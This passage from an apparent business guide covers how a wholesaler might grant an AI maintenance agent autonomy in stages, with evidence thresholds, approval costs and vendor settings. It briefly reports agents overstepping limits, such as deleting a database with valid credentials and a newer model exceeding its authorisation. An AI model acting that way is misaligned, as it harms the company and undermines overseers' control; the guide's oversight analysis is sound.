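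Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to confirm that their product-liability insurance reflects the wider range of liable companies and the longer periods for claims. Businesses should also check their other policies. For example, a policy written for cyberattacks may not cover an agent that deletes a database with valid credentials, because nobody broke in. The wholesaler should ask its insurer in writing whether its policies cover that case, and whether they cover wrong invoices that cause no physical damage.

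### The review after an incident

A review should start by preserving evidence, including by pausing routine log deletion. Someone outside the operations team should lead the review, since that team's tests and permissions may be among the causes. The reviewers can then build a timeline from the records and compare it with what people remember and what the agent reported.

For the discount fault, the reviewers would need to explain why the faulty code passed its tests, why it ran for five days, and why it reached every split order at once. The tests may have contained only orders from one warehouse. About ten customers complained, but nobody connected their complaints. The flag went on for all customers together, so there was no canary release to stop. Each of these causes needs a different remedy, with an owner and a date.

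The wholesaler should reintroduce the original fault in a test copy and confirm that the new checks catch it. Concluding that the engineer should have been more careful would not stop the next engineer or agent from making the same mistake. DORA's rules also require financial firms to analyse significant or recurring incidents, so the reviewers should look for similar cases in earlier records. If they find that nobody was responsible for connecting complaints, the wholesaler should add that task to the table of duties and name the person responsible.

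## Deciding how much autonomy to allow

The safeguards described so far reduce how often the maintenance system makes mistakes and how much harm each one does. The wholesaler still has to decide which changes the system can make without asking first. It should decide separately for each kind of action, because a system that restarts programs reliably may still be poor at correcting prices. It should also raise autonomy one level at a time, so that it can use the record from each level to help decide whether the next is safe.

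### Four steps

| Autonomy level | Evidence needed to start | Who decides | What returns the system to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watches and reports | A read-only account, and records the system can't alter | Operations team | Any attempt to change something; the team then switches the system off |
| 2. Proposes changes for approval | 59 proposals in a row that would have done no harm | Operations team and process owner | More than one harmful proposal in 20 |
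| 3. Carries out listed class 1 actions | 299 approved uses of an action without a failure | Process owner, for each action on the list | An action outside the list, or seven failures in 300 |
| 4. Releases changes within a fixed scope | A clean record in that scope, and a rehearsed rollback | Senior management and process owner | A change outside the scope, or a wrong record that the checks missed |

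At level 1, the system investigates real incidents and writes down what it would do, while engineers handle them as usual. The system must record its proposal before it can see what the engineers did. The engineers mustn't see the proposal until they have finished, or they might copy it. Somebody who wasn't involved then compares the proposal with what the engineers did.

Suppose a company compares the system's proposals with its engineers' actions in 60 incidents. In 42 the system proposed the same action as the engineers, in nine a different action that would have worked, in six a useless one and in three a harmful one. The three harmful proposals matter more than the 70% agreement because they show what the system might break. Engineers also choose badly at times, so the company should try the different actions on a test copy before counting them as mistakes. It should also count how often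 the system proposed a repair when nothing was wrong.

At level 2, people approve or reject each proposal. According to Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, an approval is a real control only if one record holds the evidence, the proposed action, the person who decided, the deadline and what the system then did. The deadline matters because people miss requests at night. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the manual for a product that runs agents on industrial data, describes a setting that cancels an action if nobody answers in time. The wholesaler should use the same rule for prices.

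At level 4 nobody reads the code before release, so the scope must be narrow enough for a person to describe the worst outcome beforehand. At the wholesaler, the scope might be the layout of internal stock reports, which no customer sees and which write nothing to the database. Senior management should make this decision, because the operations team benefits from fewer approvals and may have written the tests that would miss a fault.

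### How much evidence is enough

The numbers in the table come from the zero-failure formula used for canary releases. If 299 independent changes all succeed, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is under 1%. If the plan allows one failure, reaching the same conclusion takes 473 changes. Showing a rate under 0.1% takes 2,995 changes without a failure.

The time this takes depends on how many changes a company makes. The busier company in the review example makes 120 changes a day, of which 72 are class 1, 36 are class 2 and 12 are class 3.

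| Risk class | Under 1%, no failures | Under 1%, one failure | Under 0.1%, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 days | 7 days | 42 days |
| 2 | 8 days | 13 days | 83 days |
| 3 | 25 days | 39 days | 250 days |

Even a failure rate of 0.1% is too high for class 3, because this company would still make an irreversible mistake about every 83 days. So people should keep approving class 3 changes, however good the record. HiveMQ gives similar advice for actions it rates as critical, and would relax approval for high-risk ones only after a long record that the customer trusts.

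The wholesaler makes far fewer changes. If it releases ten a week, it needs 30 weeks to collect 299 and nearly six years to collect 2,995. A small company can't wait that long for evidence, so it has to rely more on limiting the loss from each mistake.

A company should define failure before it starts counting failures. A reasonable definition is any change that somebody had to reverse, that wrote a wrong record or that went beyond its target. The company should also choose between the two 1% plans in advance, because switching from the shorter test to the longer one after a failure raises the chance of accepting a system whose true failure rate is 1% from 5% to almost 8%. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail the 299-change test about one time in four, but the 473-change test only one time in 12.

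Suppliers may suggest relying on much less evidence. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, part of the manual for its Azure SRE Agent, recommends watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone in situations where people always approve them. If such a situation occurs once a day, four weeks without a failure show only that the failure rate is under about 10%. Constant approval is also weak evidence that the proposals were right, since tired reviewers approve bad ones too. The company should record what happened after each approval.

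### When a clean record misleads

The formula assumes that each change is an independent test. Suppose the 299 successes are restarts from only 30 incidents. If restarts within an incident tend to succeed or fail together, the company has 30 independent results, and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

Some faults also surface late. The discount fault ran for five days, so a company that stopped counting after four days would have counted the change as a success. The count should include only changes that have been in production through a month-end, which can add a month to the four days for class 1. As in a canary release, the limit is also higher if the checks miss some bad changes.

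Engineers tend to give a new system easy cases first. Suppose nine cases in ten are easy, and the system fails on 0.1% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. In a trial with only easy cases, it has a 74% chance of 299 successes in a row. Once it is given hard cases too, about 2.1% of its changes fail. The company should either choose the trial cases at random or limit the system's permission to the kind of case used in the trial.

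A track record also applies only to the model, instructions and tools that produced it. A newer model can be more capable but also more likely to exceed its authorisation, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. If the provider replaces its model every three months, no version will be in use long enough to produce 250 days of evidence.

To save time, the company can test the new version on recorded incidents and compare the actions it proposes with those that worked. Good results may justify starting it at level 2 but not level 3, because recordings can't show how production would have responded to an action that nobody took.

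### Taking autonomy away

A program outside the maintenance system should lower the autonomy level automatically, and only people should be able to raise it again. The program should lower the level after a single action outside the permitted list, but not after a single failed restart, since some restarts will fail even when the failure rate is acceptable.

The company can count ordinary failures in blocks of 300 changes and lower the level of autonomy at the seventh failure in a block. The chance of seven or more failures in a block is about 3% if the true failure rate is 1%, and 96% if the rate has risen to 4%. Smaller increases may take several blocks to detect, so people should also look at the trend across blocks.

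Withdrawing autonomy from a system gives people much more to review. If the busier company's system went back from level 3 to level 2, people would have to approve all 72 class 1 changes a day. At 20 minutes each, this would take 24 hours of work a day, compared with 1.8 hours for the sample they review now. The seven engineers have almost no time to spare, so the company should decide beforehand which changes can wait and have the system propose fewer of them. Otherwise, managers will be reluctant to lower the level when they should.

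### The cost of waiting

Approval also has a cost, because a fault continues while people investigate and decide. Suppose an outage costs $2,000 a minute. A person takes 45 minutes to restore service and the agent takes 10, so the agent saves $70,000. But if the agent takes a wrong action, the company loses another $1 million. The agent is worth using if its chance of that error is below

(45 − 10) × $2,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 7%

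This assumes the person never makes the same error. If people make it 2% of the time, the agent can make it up to 9% of the time and still be the better choice on average.

The answer changes greatly with the size of the worst loss.

| Extra loss from a wrong action | Agent is worth using below | Clean cases needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 70% | 3 |
| $1 million | 7% | 42 |
| $10 million | 0.7% | 427 |
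| $100 million | 0.07% | 4,279 |

An average is the wrong guide if the loss would bankrupt the company. If the agent has a 0.05% chance of making a $100 million error in each outage, it still saves money on average. But a company with 20 outages a year would have about a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year, which its owners might not accept for a saving of $1.4 million.

The calculation so far compares the agent with a person working alone, but it is often better to have the agent investigate and a person approve the action. The value of approval depends on both the agent's error rate and the share of wrong actions the approver catches. If approval adds five minutes, it costs $10,000 per outage. With an approver who catches every wrong action, approval is worth that cost whenever the agent's error rate is above 1%. If the approver catches only 13.6% of them, the share of planted dangerous commands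 that people refused in Anthropic's test, the error rate must be above about 7%.

The discount fault costs only $250 an hour. If a wrong price change would cost $30,000, skipping an hour's wait for approval makes sense only when the error rate is under 0.8%. If the approver is asleep for ten hours, that threshold rises to about 8%, but it would be simpler to have a deputy on call.

The same reasoning helps set the standard for level 4. If reviewing a change to an internal stock report costs $25 in staff time and a bad change costs $500 to fix, skipping the review saves money when fewer than 5% of changes are bad. A company needs 59 clean changes to show that its error rate is that low, which takes about 30 weeks at two changes a week. The 1% limit used for level 3 is also just a starting point, and a company should replace it once it knows its own losses.

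### Should companies allow more autonomy now?

The first argument for wider autonomy is that requiring approval achieves little in practice, because people approve nearly everything they see. A company that makes its engineers approve every restart delays the restarts, gets little protection and uses up attention that the engineers need for price changes and deletions. Limits outside the model protect the company better. If a limit cuts the worst loss from $1 million to $100,000, the acceptable error rate rises from 7% to 70%, a larger gain than any new model is likely to offer. A company that could save $70,000 on each of ten outages a year also loses $700,000 for every year it spends collecting evidence.

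Supporters of approval requirements can reply that a record of ordinary successes is weak evidence about rare disasters. A system can restart programs correctly thousands of times and then delete a database, and a record long enough to rule this out would take longer to build than a model stays in use. A maintenance system can also repeat one misunderstanding in hundreds of places within minutes, whereas an engineer would usually make the mistake once. By the time the company notices the pattern, its staff may be out of practice. On this view, if approvers are inattentive, the company should send them fewer requests with better evidence, since a good approval takes only a few minutes.

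The case for autonomy is stronger for restarting frozen programs at the wholesaler, because customers can't order while the software is down and a cap of three restarts an hour limits the damage. Price changes are better suited to approval, since waiting does little harm and a wrong change could affect every customer. That conclusion could change if evidence showed both that agents rarely get pricing changes wrong and that independent checks catch the errors they do make. The benchmarks described earlier provide little evidence on either point.

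### Where products set the line in late 2026

Suppliers allow their agents different amounts of autonomy. According to New Relic's documentation, its Autopilot agent only recommends actions, and a person reviews them and carries them out. Its newer agent for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, goes slightly further by writing the code for a repair. Engineers still review and run that code, according to DQ Channels. Both agents are close to level 2.

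New Relic's marketing has been less cautious than its documentation. *AIOps that stops incidents before they start* describes Autopilot, under its former name, as an agent that carries out targeted fixes by itself and needs human approval only for critical actions. The documentation is the better guide to what a customer will get, but the difference is a good reason to test a product before relying on either. New Relic does expect customers to automate some repairs as they gain confidence.

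Amazon Web Services (AWS) had advised customers to give its DevOps Agent only read permissions, but on 25 August 2026 it added the ability to make changes. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test of this feature and includes extracts from AWS's documentation. The feature is off until a customer sets up a role for it and enables it. A person must then approve every change, and the agent gets temporary credentials for that operation only.

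DevOps Agent operates at level 2, and it also has limits that approval can't override. It won't delete resources or change the boundaries on its own permissions, and it can perform only operations on a list that AWS maintains. In Takayama's test, it added a missing network route after approval but couldn't restore a missing firewall rule, because that operation wasn't on the list. The ready-made role permits almost everything except managing accounts and identities, so customers that want tighter limits have to write their own. AWS describes a similar arrangement for code repairs, also at level 2, in which an agent opens a pull request, a developer approves it and a separate program releases it.

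Azure SRE Agent has the widest range of settings and the most confusing defaults. In Review mode, the agent asks before it changes anything in a customer's Azure systems. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports. A new agent starts in Review mode, but Microsoft's documentation says that each incident response plan and scheduled task defaults to Autonomous. The agent's mode applies to a plan or task only if nobody has set a mode for it. A customer who sees "Review" on the agent's settings page could therefore have a plan that lets the agent act without approval. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents.

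Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds separate rules. In Autonomous mode, it may go beyond level 3, because Microsoft says it can carry out any action available through Azure's command-line tool. The customer has to narrow the agent's permissions to create something like a list of approved actions.

Honeycomb, which sells tools for understanding how software behaves in production, announced its own agents in November. Honeycomb (2026) says they act only within set limits. This could describe anything from level 1 to level 4, so a buyer should ask what limits apply on the first day. Edge Delta, another supplier, starts new accounts at a level where agents draft changes but can't apply them. This is safer than relying on each customer to find the right setting.

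Honeycomb has also published a target for its own engineers. By the end of 2026, the company wants to merge at least 25% of its pull requests after review by AI alone, while keeping the share of changes that fail below 3%. Its engineers produce up to 70 pull requests on a peak weekday, according to Fong-Jones (2026) in *30 to 70 PRs a day*. In September, Majors and Nakashima (2026) wrote in *AI Norms & Values, Part 2 of 3* that the company was close to this target but that the workload from incidents already needed correcting.

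If the 3% covers all changes, the failure rate could be much higher among those that nobody reviewed. That unreviewed 25% could fail 12% of the time and the company would still average 3%, provided the other 75% never failed. A company that sets such a target should measure the unreviewed changes separately.

### A checklist for the invoicing system

The wholesaler should be able to answer yes to every question for a level before it allows that level.

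Level 1, for the whole system:

- Does the maintenance system have its own read-only account, with no way to open stored credentials?
- Do the checks compare invoices with order confirmations, and split orders with unsplit ones?
- Do programs outside the agent write the records?

Level 2, for prices, credit notes and code:

- Would the last 59 proposals have done no harm?
- Does each request show the exact change, the contract clause and the affected orders at both prices?
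- Is there a named approver with a deputy, and does an unanswered request lapse?
- Do approvers catch most planted faults?

Level 3, for restarting programs only:

- Have 299 approved restarts succeeded, across many separate incidents?
- Does the policy check refuse a fourth restart within an hour?
- Can any engineer on duty stop the system?
- Can staff handle the extra approvals if the system returns to level 2?

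Level 4, for the layout of internal stock reports only:

- Have 59 changes succeeded, each through at least one month-end?
- Do the system's permissions prevent it from changing prices, invoices and the ledger?
- Have staff rehearsed the rollback, and repaired a planted fault without the agent, in the last three months?

At every level:

- Do two people have to approve any deletion of invoices or database fields?
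- Do only people apply changes to tests, alarms, permissions and release scripts?
- Are the backups out of the system's reach, and has somebody restored one recently?
- Does a new model version return the system to level 2 until it has built its own record?
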